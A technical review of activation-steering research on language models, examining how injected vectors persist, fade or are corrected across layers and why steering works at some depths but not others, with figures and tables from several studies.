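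Even with a perfect measurement of the angle, we wouldn't know what a vector does. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that hinted at a wrong answer, for example by including the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. They tried to steer the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. They computed two vectors as differences of means, one from the model's own answers and one from template answers, and optimised two others by gradient descent to make suitable sentences more likely.

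In all three models tested, the optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means vectors at the same layer, with absolute similarities of at most 0.04. Yet the four methods had similar effects. In Gemma 3 12B, all four raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU.

This evidence is incomplete because the cosines come from a different dataset, the science benchmark GPQA. On GPQA, the vector made from the model's own answers raised mentions of the professor by only about 6 points (±9), and the two smaller models hardly responded on average. Effects this close to zero can easily look similar. Cosines from the MMLU vectors would make the result much stronger.

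The risk-taking experiments measured angles and effects on the same tasks. Vectors made from instructions and vectors made from the model's own choices both changed how many risks the model took. *Representational Control* removed from each kind of vector the part it shared with the other, and both kept about 92% of their effect. Removing the same directions from the model's activations at every layer reduced the effect more, to 61% for instructions and 40% for choices. So vectors that point in different directions where they are added may still depend on some of the same later computation. Similarly, a concept's vectors at two layers could be very different, and either might still steer the model at both layers.

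High similarities need to be interpreted as carefully as low ones. In Gemma 3 12B, Nguyen and colleagues found a similarity of 0.82 between the vector for the professor hint, taken from layer 15, and the vector for a hint presented as an unethical insider tip, taken from layer 41. If the direction changed independently at each layer, with a similarity of 0.89 between adjacent layers, we would expect a similarity of about 0.05 across those 26 layers, even if both vectors were for the same hint.

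This is probably because a few directions with very large activations dominate many differences in these models, whatever the examples are about. It could also mean that one direction for acknowledging hints lasts through most of the model. But in Gemma 3 4B, where steering had almost no effect, two vectors for the same purpose had a cosine of −0.84, and vectors that really represented acknowledgement should not point in opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues compared their cosines with those of random directions, which are within about 0.02 of zero, but this baseline does not account for dominant directions. Vectors made after shuffling the labels of the answers would be a better control.

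### Stable bands and injection windows

In Llama 2 Chat, the layers where steering works hardly overlap with the layers where a concept's direction is most stable. Steering with the layer-13 vector works in the first half of the model, where the behaviour directions change faster, and stops working from around layer 17, in the second half, where they change more slowly.

The arithmetic of the residual stream helps explain this. If a concept's vector has length 10 and a block adds a perpendicular vector of length 5 to it, the new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the old one. If the concept's vector has length 50, the same addition gives a similarity of 0.995. A direction can therefore become steady because earlier blocks have made the vector long. This steadiness doesn't show that the remaining blocks use the concept, because a block that ignores the concept also leaves its direction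 unchanged.

The persona directions also stay stable to the end of both models, well past the best steering layers. Izawa and colleagues took their layers for residual-stream steering from earlier work on the same models, which had tested every fourth layer. They used layer 16 for Llama, just after the sharp turn at layer 14, and layer 20 for most personas in Qwen, where the turn occurs. The best layer is therefore near the start of the stable band, except for hallucination in Qwen, where it was layer 16, several layers before the turn.

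Zones have not proved a reliable guide either. Henry's tests did not support the prediction that intervening in the middle of a zone would work best. In three models examined more closely, removing the direction at the end of the deepest zone reduced the final separation most for 40 of 42 concepts with more than one zone. This is compatible with the failure of late injection in Llama 2, because Henry measured the separation in the residual stream itself, where a late change shows up directly. In a behaviour test, the remaining blocks must also turn the change into the right answer.

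A small pilot experiment suggests that changes in a concept's direction between layers may still limit steering in deep layers. Henry mentions it as preliminary outside work on sentiment in the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B. A single settled direction steered well in the shallow and middle zones but had almost no effect in the deep zone. Adding a different vector at each layer of the deep zone, to follow the direction as it changed, produced the strongest effect. But this method also steers at more layers, and nobody had independently confirmed that the text stayed coherent at the highest strength. A fair test would add one fixed vector at the same layers, with the same total strength.

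## What later layers do to an injected vector

Later blocks can't delete an injected vector, but they can cancel it by adding updates that point the opposite way. To see whether this happens, researchers run the model with and without the injection and compare the two residual streams at a later layer m:

δ(m) = h′(m) − h(m) = αv + response of blocks l to m−1

This is the earlier formula for the direct and response parts, stopped at layer m instead of at the end of the network. The part of δ(m) that lies along v shows how much of the injection is left:

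s(m) = δ(m) · v / (α|v|²)

Just after the injection, s is 1. It stays at 1 if the vector doesn't change the later blocks' outputs or changes them only in directions perpendicular to it, rises if they reinforce the vector, and falls to 0 if they cancel it. Steering can still work after cancellation, because a block may already have used the vector or copied it to another token.

### Early injections that fade

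Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate the story's happiness, sadness or another emotion from 0 to 10. They trained linear probes at layers throughout the model to predict these ratings from the residual stream, then used a probe's weights as a steering vector. When they added the happiness vector at layer 8 alone, the output of that layer's probe changed, but the change disappeared from the probes within a few layers and the model's ratings stayed the same. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the change lasted to the output. They concluded that later layers had corrected the injection at layer 8.

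The probes can't quite establish this, because each one measures only its own direction. If the probe directions at layers 8 and 12 have little in common, the probe at layer 12 won't detect the vector even if s is still 1. Trained vectors pose a similar problem. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that the shift from an early one doesn't simply turn into the later layer's own steering direction. Steering at eight layers also adds more in total than steering at one. Comparing it with a single injection of the same total strength would show whether the number of layers matters.

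Difference-of-means vectors did change the ratings when Bigelow and colleagues added them at a single layer, so the probe vector didn't fail because of a general barrier to early steering. A probe's weights only have to predict a rating, and they can do that by relying on directions that later blocks don't use.

Better evidence of correction comes from diffusion language models, which don't write from left to right. They start with a row of masked positions and fill in some of them at each step. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, studied how two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, represent the share of the answer they have already filled in. They sorted activations into 100 stages by this share and computed the average activation μ for each stage at each layer. To shift the model from its real stage t to a false stage t̂, they applied

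h ← h − μ(t) + μ(t̂)

at every token. This adds a difference of means at its natural length.

Steering LLaDA at layer 6 made probes at the next layers read a false stage, but the readings drifted back and were almost the same as without steering by the final blocks. But steering towards t̂ = 100, the stage of a finished answer, left a lasting error when it was applied early in the writing process, and the shift persisted up to layer 31. Near the end, when most of the answer was finished, the shift faded within a few layers.

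LLaDA can probably correct its stage signal because the masks remain in the input, where later attention steps can in effect count them again. Rulli and colleagues conclude that both models recompute the signal several times across their depth. Later layers could also recompute a story's happiness, since its sentences remain in the input too. A neutral prompt contains much less that contradicts a persona vector, so later blocks may have less information with which to correct it.

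In LLaDA, the vectors for a given stage point in similar directions at most layers, so a change of direction is less likely to explain the fading here than in the story experiment. Yet steering at shallow layers had about the same effect on the output as adding random vectors of equal length. The strongest effects came from late layers, such as layer 29 in LLaDA and layer 25 in Dream, where steering toward a later stage made the models more confident in their predictions. Steering at early layers can therefore be ineffective even when a concept keeps roughly the same direction through most of a network.

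Rulli and colleagues also found that the stage vectors from attention and MLP outputs within a layer point in nearly opposite directions, and they suggest that this helps the model correct errors. The persona vectors described earlier showed a similar opposition before their sharp turn. Nobody has tested whether removing the opposition stops the correction.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses a related idea to explain its choice of layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the sparse-autoencoder features came from layer 50, but adding them at layer 33 produced clearer cases of the model resisting the steering. The paper suggests that an earlier injection leaves more computation to process the disturbance and perhaps correct it. In Gemma 2 27B, resistance was also more common at layer 22 than at layer 34. But the researchers chose layers 33 and 22 because steering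 there produced more resistance or clearer cases of it, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why size matters

The lasting effect of the most extreme target in LLaDA suggests that correction has a limit. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found something similar in ordinary language models. It gradually moved the stream just after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output hardly changed for part of the way, then changed sharply as the stream crossed a boundary. Models with random weights had no such stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size.

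If every model has such regions, a weak vector could fail and a stronger one in the same direction could succeed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the direction matters too. At layer 2 of six models, they turned the stream towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how far this moved the stream at the second-to-last layer. Small turns had little effect. They defined the plateau-breaking angle as the angle at which the effect passed a threshold.

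They then compared turns towards one concept, such as wealth or gender, with turns towards a mixture of two. Let x and y be the sizes of the push along the two concepts, and let x₁ and y₁ be the sizes needed to pass the threshold with one concept alone. The boundary follows

(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

If p is 2, the model responds to the mixture as readily as to either concept. A larger p means the mixture has to be stronger to get the same response. For wealth and gender in Gemma 2 9B, p was 2.40. It was about 2.3 for difference-of-means vectors across the models and about 2 for random directions.

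So the models do seem to treat concept directions differently, as they should if later layers remove noise but let real concepts through, but the difference is small. If both concepts need the same push alone, a p of 2.40 means that an even mixture needs a push only about 6% larger. At any given angle, concept directions moved the later stream further than random ones for most prompts, but sometimes for only 63% of them. This difference is probably too small to explain by itself why a probe vector fails completely where a difference of means works.

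Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, also describe self-correcting paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They reduced the residual stream to two dimensions and replaced it with points from a grid. The full stream has 4,096 dimensions and can return to its usual path in two while remaining far from it in the rest, so their result is weak evidence about whether later layers remove a particular steering vector.

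### Late injections that come too late

Correction by later blocks can't easily explain why late steering fails, because a vector added late passes through fewer of them. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) followed an injected vector through Llama 3.1 8B to find out what goes wrong. They showed the model ten sentences, added a concept vector to the tokens of one, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. Rubin and colleagues gave OLMo 3 32B a similar task.

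The model did best with injections at layers 0 to 5. At layer 2 it found the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but at layers 11 to 20 it did no better than chance. In a second task, the model had to say which of two sentences had the stronger injection, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy reached 83% at layer 3 but averaged 47% at layers 15 to 30.

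These tasks are more informative than asking whether an injection happened, because a general push towards "yes" can't help the model pick one sentence out of ten. When this model was asked whether an injection happened, a strong injection at layer 0 raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19, which looked like detection. But the injection raised the same score by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

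To see how the early signal reaches the answer, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2. At layer 3, the last token's attention shifted most towards the altered sentence in all 32 heads, on every trial. In layers 20 to 31, this happened in only 37% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. The answer took many more layers to form. The logit lens, applied to the last token's residual stream, gave the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

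Meanwhile, the projection of δ(m) onto v, which is s(m) times the vector's original length, fell roughly exponentially with depth. This is much better evidence of correction than a probe reading, because the projection would have stayed constant if later blocks had ignored the vector. The cosine similarity between the steered and unsteered streams also returned towards 1, but growth of the stream could cause that without any correction.

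Hahami and colleagues combine the two results to explain why late injections fail. They argue that too few layers remain to form the answer, and that the model also weakens the vector before it can take effect. The first part fits their measurements well. The second is less convincing. Fading may limit how long the model has to use an early vector, but a vector added at layer 2 passes through many more weakening blocks than one added at layer 20 and still works far better.

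The strengths could also explain some of the late failure. All the vectors had length 1 before scaling, and every layer got the same range of strengths, so the injected vectors were probably smaller relative to the stream at later layers. Rubin and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling to the stream's length, and accuracy in OLMo still fell by more than half when they injected six blocks later. So weak late injections can't be the whole explanation unless the two models differ a great deal.

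How later layers carry a vector's effect to the output also depends on the task. Finding an altered sentence seems to involve a change in which tokens the attention heads attend to. Refusal vectors depend little on such a change. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, freezing all attention scores reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83%. Refusal vectors act mainly by changing the information the heads copy, so results on locating sentences may not show which layers a refusal vector needs.

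### Effects that appear long after the injection

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concept vectors to layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which has 64 layers, while the model processed the first turn of a conversation. They then switched off the steering and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The vector was not added to the question's tokens, so it could affect them only through attention to the earlier tokens.

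The probability of "yes", read at each layer with the logit lens, didn't differ clearly between runs with and without an injection until about layer 48, six layers above the top of the injected range. With an injection, it came close to 100% at layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply over the last two or three layers. When the prompt included a text explaining how a model could detect its earlier states, the probability at the output was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. Without that text, the injection raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

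The information may arrive before layer 48. The logit lens shows only what the final matrix can already convert to "yes", and the model may hold the same information in another form at layer 30. But turning it into an answer evidently takes many blocks. This agrees with the slow build-up in Llama, and with the peak in Claude Opus 4.1 for injections two thirds of the way through the network, which leave a third of the blocks to produce a report.

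The drop at the end is a different kind of correction, in which later blocks suppress the answer that the vector led to. They can't be removing the vector from the answering token, because it was never there. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late suppression in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. One possible cause is training that teaches models to deny unusual abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing directions linked to refusal from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't test whether the same mechanism causes the drop in Qwen.

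An injection can therefore have a large effect inside the model and almost none on its output. In a layer sweep that scored only the output, such an injection would look like a failure, even though most of the later blocks passed its effect along.

### Taking the vector out again

Removing an injected vector is the most direct way to test whether later blocks still depend on it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) did this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They used function vectors, the sums of attention-head outputs that Todd and colleagues used to convey a task. Shih and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B prompts with ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that "dog" might be paired with "gato" (cat). Adding the function vector at the last token can restore the right behaviour.

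They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later layer m. The subtraction removes the direct part exactly and leaves whatever the blocks in between have added:

h′(m) − αv = h(m) + response of blocks l to m−1

If those blocks had already turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the model should still give the right answer after the vector is subtracted. Shih and colleagues tested this with seven vectors in each model. In all fourteen cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless they did it late in the network. The earliest block at which much of the effect survived ranged from 22 to 24 in Qwen, about 79% to 86% of the way through, and from 18 to 25 in Llama, about 56% to 78%.

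So even after ten or more blocks had processed the vector, their response wasn't enough without the direct part. But the direct part can't produce the answer alone either. When Shih and colleagues added the vector only after the final block, where no later block could respond, its effect was −0.03 in Qwen and 0.06 in Llama, on a scale where 1 is the benefit of the correct prompt. Neither differed clearly from zero. The researchers treat the group of tests that included this one as inconclusive, because the errors in matching the length of a separate control vector were about ten times the limit they had set. But the result is what we would expect for a task whose answer changes with every word.

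The skip connections therefore seem to keep the vector available, while blocks in the late-middle or later layers seem to combine it with the word in the question. This supports the earlier explanation of why function vectors fail when researchers add them late, and suggests that the important blocks in Llama have run by about block 25.

The test doesn't identify those blocks, and subtraction is itself a large disturbance. Comparison vectors added and subtracted in the same way began to affect the answer at blocks 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. So by the block where the task effect survives subtraction, general disturbances survive it too. Shih and colleagues conclude only that they found no sign of an early, self-sustaining task state.

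### Natural activations and much larger vectors

Shih and colleagues also asked whether a function vector recreates the activation that the model has when it sees correct examples. For each shuffled prompt they made a matching prompt with the right answers and took the last token's stream from it. Copying this stream into the shuffled run after every remaining block gave the right answer on all 64 test prompts in each model. They used the resulting gain as the unit for all other effects:

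E = average gain from the change / average gain from copying at all remaining blocks

The gain is the rise in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Because the copying includes the last block, an E of 1 is close to what the model would do if it simply had the correct prompt. They tested past-tense conversion at block 7 of Qwen and translation at block 8 of Llama:

| Change at the chosen block | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
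|---|---:|---:|
| Function vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Stream copied from the correct prompt at this block only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural change lengthened to match the function vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

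The natural change is the difference between the streams for the correct and shuffled prompts. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The steering vectors that worked were much longer, at 210.80 in Qwen (77 times the natural change) and 20.22 in Llama (26 times). Copying the real activation at one block gave less than 2% of the full gain in either model. At these layers, steering worked without recreating the model's own state, and in Qwen it didn't require the vector for the right task.

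The failure of small vectors doesn't necessarily mean that later layers correct them, because the effect could simply be proportional to vector length. In Qwen, proportionality predicts that shortening the vector 77 times would reduce the effect from 0.544 to 0.007, which matches the measured value. In Llama, it predicts 0.032, and the measured value was 0.017, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.035. A plateau would make the effect of a small vector less than proportional, and neither model shows a clear sign of that.

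The natural change is probably small because the model hasn't identified the task yet. Shih and colleagues built these function vectors from heads in blocks 16 to 18 of Qwen and block 13 of Llama, well after the blocks where they added the vectors. At block 7 or 8, the last token may contain little about the task, so copying its stream transfers little. The earlier tokens also come from the shuffled prompt, so later heads still attend to the wrong examples. The one-block test therefore rules out a complete task state at that token and layer, but not one that forms later, as Shih and colleagues acknowledge.

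It is also a concrete example of a vector working when added before the layer it came from. Llama's own activations at block 8 hardly contain the change that the researchers impose there, and subtracting the vector many blocks later still removes its effect. Injection in the early part of this window seems to work because the skip connections carry the vector to blocks that can use it, as the discussion of the layer-13 vectors suggested.

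Another experiment by Shih and colleagues shows that a change of natural size can last when later blocks use it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, they added the difference between the average layer 12 activations for the bit's two values. They did not enlarge the difference or change the visible token.

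The model computed the next state from the edited bit 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits. In the first version, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. The edit must have remained usable for about ten blocks, so the model doesn't erase every small change along the way. But the same edit failed in models that hadn't learned to write down each state, so what later blocks have learned to read matters at least as much as the size of the change.

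### Can correction and persistence both be right?

Two of these results appear to contradict each other. Bigelow and colleagues added a happiness vector at layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B, and probes stopped detecting it within a few layers. Shih and colleagues added a function vector at block 8 of the version of the same model without chat training, and its effect still depended on the vector more than ten blocks later. This model therefore can't have a general mechanism that quickly removes any vector added at that depth.

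The function vector was 26 times as long as the natural change, so it may have been too large for later blocks to cancel. It was also made from the outputs of an attention head, which later blocks normally read, whereas a probe's weights need not match anything the model writes. Difference-of-means vectors worked at a single layer in the story experiment, which suggests that the kind of vector matters, though a difference in strength could have contributed. Adding all three kinds at layer 8 at the same length, and measuring s(m) for each, would separate the two explanations.

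The subtraction test does not rule out partial correction. Suppose a vector starts with length 10 and later blocks cancel 4 of it. The remaining 6 may be enough to steer the model. If a researcher then subtracts the original 10, the stream ends up at −4 along that direction, and the steering effect disappears or reverses. The effect would also disappear if the blocks had cancelled nothing. The test therefore shows that the effect still depends on what is left of the vector, but it does not measure how much is left.

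An injected vector can also fade at one token while its effect lasts at another. In the sentence task, attention started to copy information about the altered sentence one layer after the injection, so the answer built up at the last token even as the vector faded. Researchers inject a function vector at the last token itself, where the blocks that produce the answer use it many layers later. A vector injected early at a distant token may therefore need to last only a few layers, while one injected at the answering token may have to last until it reaches the blocks that use it.

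## Vectors trained separately for each layer

When a difference-of-means vector fails at a layer, the layer may be a poor place to steer, or the averaging may have produced a poor direction. Researchers can find out which by training a vector for that layer. They start with a vector of zeros or random numbers, add it while the model runs, score the output, and adjust the vector by gradient descent until the score stops improving. The model's weights stay fixed. Training also sets the vector's length, so researchers don't have to choose a strength separately.

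A vector trained at one layer estimates the best result that adding a constant vector there can achieve. If it works, steering at that layer is possible. Failure is weaker evidence that it is impossible, because training can stop at a mediocre vector when a better one exists, and some layers are harder to train than others. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained single vectors at nine layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for the same number of steps. Final accuracy closely followed the strength of the training signal that reached each layer (rank correlation 0.92).

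### Making GPT-2 write a given sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, trained vectors of this kind a year before activation addition was introduced. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 blocks, and sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia. For each sentence, they trained a vector to make the model write exactly that sentence when given only a start marker. They scored the model's output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a target text and is 100 for a perfect copy.

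Adding the vector after any block except the last gave a BLEU score of at least 95, but adding it after the last block gave only 6. A vector added after the last block has only its direct part, so it favours much the same words at every position, while a sentence needs different words at different positions.

Vectors added to the embedding also did badly, with a BLEU of 34. Subramani and colleagues suspect this is because the embedding contains only low-level information. That can't be the whole explanation, because the skip connections carry the vector on to the later blocks. Vectors added after the first block's attention step still scored only 33, but those added after its MLP step scored 98, so this MLP's response to the vector probably causes the low scores.

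The injection window for these sentences therefore covers almost all of GPT-2. This probably doesn't mean that the model has a direction for one particular line of film dialogue that stays the same from the first block to the eleventh. The vectors also seem to contain different information at different depths. The cosine similarity between two sentences' vectors matched human ratings of the sentences' similarity best in the middle layers, even though vectors from most other layers reproduced the sentences almost as well.

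Within a layer, training gave more consistent results. The researchers trained eight vectors from different random starting points for each of 64 sentences, and all eight worked for 63 of them. Vectors for the same sentence clustered together, and their average reproduced that sentence almost perfectly.

### One vector per layer for mathematics

Later researchers trained vectors to improve a skill. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a vector for every layer at once, and these vectors could match full fine-tuning. But vectors trained together adapt to each other, so it is hard to tell what each layer contributes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues therefore trained one vector at a time, with no steering at any other layer.

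They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 blocks, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, and a program checked them. Each answer then received an advantage:

advantage = reward for this answer − average reward for all answers to the same problem

Training adjusted the vector to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The researchers tested the results on six mathematics benchmarks, including problems from the American competitions AIME and AMC. They let the model sample its next token at random from its predicted probabilities, as in training, and repeated the tests with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Average accuracy in per cent was:

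| Where the vector was added | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nowhere | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| First layer | 35.1 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| Second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| All layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | 25.8 |

With sampling, every single-layer vector raised average accuracy. In Qwen, the vectors at layers 0 to 22 scored between 35% and 40%. In Llama, the vectors at every layer but the last scored between 20% and 25%. The best single vector in each model gave about nine tenths of the gain from steering at all layers.

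When the model's outputs were sampled, no vector used alone matched steering at all layers, but several in Qwen did with greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues conclude that single vectors act on the right mechanisms but can't make the model's choices decisive enough. The greedy comparison is less certain for Llama because the paper lists identical all-layer results for both kinds of decoding, which may be a mistake.

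Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, also makes Llama's window look much narrower. Without a vector, Llama scores 21.5% with greedy decoding, about the same as with sampling and a vector at many of the late layers, so those vectors may mainly make its choices less random. With greedy decoding, vectors at layers 16 to 31 added at most 2.7 points, while the best one, at layer 10, added about 5. Qwen's window still looks wide, since even the vector at its worst layer added more than 6 points with greedy decoding.

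### A gap in the window

In Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 each scored about 21% with sampling, much lower than the 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at points between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Adding a vector just after layer 25's input normalisation largely restored performance. This normalisation step apparently limits what the layer 24 vector can do.

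The gap is still surprising, because a vector that works after layer 25 could also be added after layer 24, and the skip connection would carry it unchanged to the same point. Either layer 25's response to that vector interferes with its effect, or training didn't find it. Training does seem to have found different solutions at the two layers. The change caused by layer 24's vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the vector trained at layer 25, compared with 0.68 between the change caused by layer 23's vector and the vector trained at layer 24.

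The likely cause of this gap is a single normalisation step. In an ordinary sweep, someone might take such a gap as a sign that the model stops representing the concept at layer 23 and starts again at layer 25.

### Following the change to later layers

Vectors trained at many layers work about equally well, possibly because the layers in between turn an early vector into the one a later layer would need. Training at each layer would then find the same solution at a different stage.

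To test this, Sinii and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered streams at later layers. Let v_i be the vector trained at layer i, and let δ_i(m) be the change it causes at layer m. For each pair of layers, they averaged two cosine similarities over the tokens in their data:

consistency = average of cos( δ_i(m), mean δ_i(m) )

alignment = average of cos( δ_i(m), v_m )

Consistency measures whether the injection pushes all tokens in the same direction at layer m. Alignment measures whether that direction is the one that training found at layer m. For the vector added at layer 4 of Qwen, the results were:

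| Measured at layer | Consistency | Alignment |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 27 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

Injecting at other layers produced the same pattern. In Qwen, consistency was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection. It then fell, but stayed at about 0.3 or higher and rose again near the final layer. In Llama, consistency was at least 0.74 one layer after the injection and never fell below 0.24. Alignment was usually between 0.2 and 0.7 one layer after the injection, then dropped towards zero.

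Some of this consistency is expected because the direct part is the same at every token, so a consistency of 0.3 doesn't show that later blocks treat the vector as one stable concept.

The alignment figures make the two directions look slightly further apart than they are, because they include the scatter between tokens. If we divide by consistency, we get a rough estimate of the similarity between the average change and the local vector:

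cos( mean δ_i(m), v_m ) ≈ alignment / consistency

At layer 15, this gives 0.13 / 0.51 = 0.25, or an angle of about 75 degrees. At layer 27, it gives 0.21, which agrees with the researchers' direct measurement at the end of the network. These values are well above chance, which is about 0.02 in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, but the early vector clearly doesn't turn into the later one.

### Can perpendicular vectors do the same thing?

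Different directions could still have the same effect. In 2024, Jacob and Turner reported finding more than 800 perpendicular vectors that made a model write code. Sinii and colleagues tested this possibility at layers 14 and 15 of their own setup by training further vectors required to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. Accuracy fell with each new vector, which they took as evidence that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

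A newer experiment seems to weaken this evidence. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to imitate models that had improved through reinforcement learning. They trained eight sets of vectors one after another, each with one vector per steered layer, and made each set perpendicular to all the earlier ones at every layer. On science questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. Perpendicular vectors can therefore sometimes produce similar scores, so low alignment between two layers' vectors doesn't prove that the layers use different mechanisms. The experiments differ in several ways, including the task and the number of layers steered at once, so we can't tell why their results disagree.

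The average changes also become more similar by the end of the network. In Qwen, the final changes from any two injection layers before the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. They formed two groups, one for injection at layers 0 to 17 and one for layers 18 to 26. Earlier in the network, the changes differed greatly from the vectors trained for later layers, so the responses of later blocks probably produce most of the final similarity. The vectors may therefore produce similar final changes through different intermediate ones, perhaps using some of the same late blocks. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful control, because late blocks might push any large disturbance in a common direction.

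The last layer's vector is the exception. Its similarity to the average changes from the other layers was only about 0.21, so it probably improves the answers in a different way.

### What the last two layers do

Sinii and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen's last-layer vector, which affects the output only directly, and found that it pointed most strongly towards the token "To". They then compared the model's token probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 problems. The largest increases were again for "To", mostly at the first token of the answer.

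To test whether this explains the improvement, they removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the gain from adding the vector at this layer. An answer that opens with "To" may be more likely to describe the method first, as in "To solve this, we first…", and then work through the steps.

In Llama, the last-layer vector pointed less clearly towards any one token, but it mainly promoted "Step" at the start of the answer. Adding "Step" to the prompt also helped. With greedy decoding, it helped more than the vector did, probably because the vector is still applied at every later token, where "Step" is no longer useful.

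Cai and colleagues found more direct evidence that this lack of flexibility limits late vectors. Their fixed vectors also worked well at early and middle layers and worse near the output, even though the training gradients at early and late layers were of similar size. They then let the strength depend on the token:

h ← h + g(h) · b

Here b is one fixed direction, and g(h) is a number that the method computes from the token's own activation. Varying the strength by token in this way improved performance at all four late layers tested. A control with the same number of trained parameters but a constant strength didn't reproduce the improvement. At late layers, g(h) was usually close to 0 or 1, so the method mostly switched the vector on for some tokens and off for others. A useful direction therefore existed at these layers, but adding it to every token worked less well than adding it selectively.

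The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer also works through the last block's MLP. When Sinii and colleagues routed it around the whole block, its benefit fell to about that of the last-layer vector. When they routed it around only the attention step, it kept more than half of its benefit.

They traced the rest to one attention head. An attention head uses queries and keys to decide how much to take from each token, and values to decide what to take. Adding the vector to any single head's queries or keys had little effect, but adding it to the values of one head restored the full benefit. This doesn't depend on which tokens the head attends to. If the same vector v is added to the values at every token, and the head's attention weights are a₁, a₂ and so on, the extra output before the head's final projection is

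a₁ · Wv + a₂ · Wv + … = Wv

because the weights add up to 1. Here W is the head's value matrix. The head just passes a transformed copy of v to the MLP. A vector trained directly at the point between attention and MLP did as well as the original.

This vector also promotes "To", but it changes later words as well. For example, it made Qwen more likely to write "calculations" instead of "solution", which the researchers suggest may make the model less likely to finish too early. In Llama, no single head explained the part of the effect that depends on attention, so several heads probably contribute.

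### Equal scores from different mechanisms

A wide window can therefore contain vectors that improve the same score in different ways. In Qwen, greedy decoding gives 38.7% with the last layer's vector and 39.6% with the vector from the layer before. The last layer's vector mostly supplies an opening word, while the other depends heavily on an MLP, so the width of this window is no evidence that a single direction for mathematical reasoning persists through the network.

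Vectors that fix mostly the same problems can still point in different directions. Vakada and colleagues compared two sets of all-layer vectors for Qwen2.5 7B. They trained one set by rewarding answers that agreed with the model's own majority vote, and the other by rewarding correct answers. Out of 500 problems, both sets fixed 129, and 43 more were fixed by only one of them. But the overall cosine similarity between the sets was 0.17. It was between 0.22 and 0.33 in the earliest layers and about zero at the end, where the logit lens also gave different words for the two sets. Some problems may be easy to fix in many ways, so the overlap in problems is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks.

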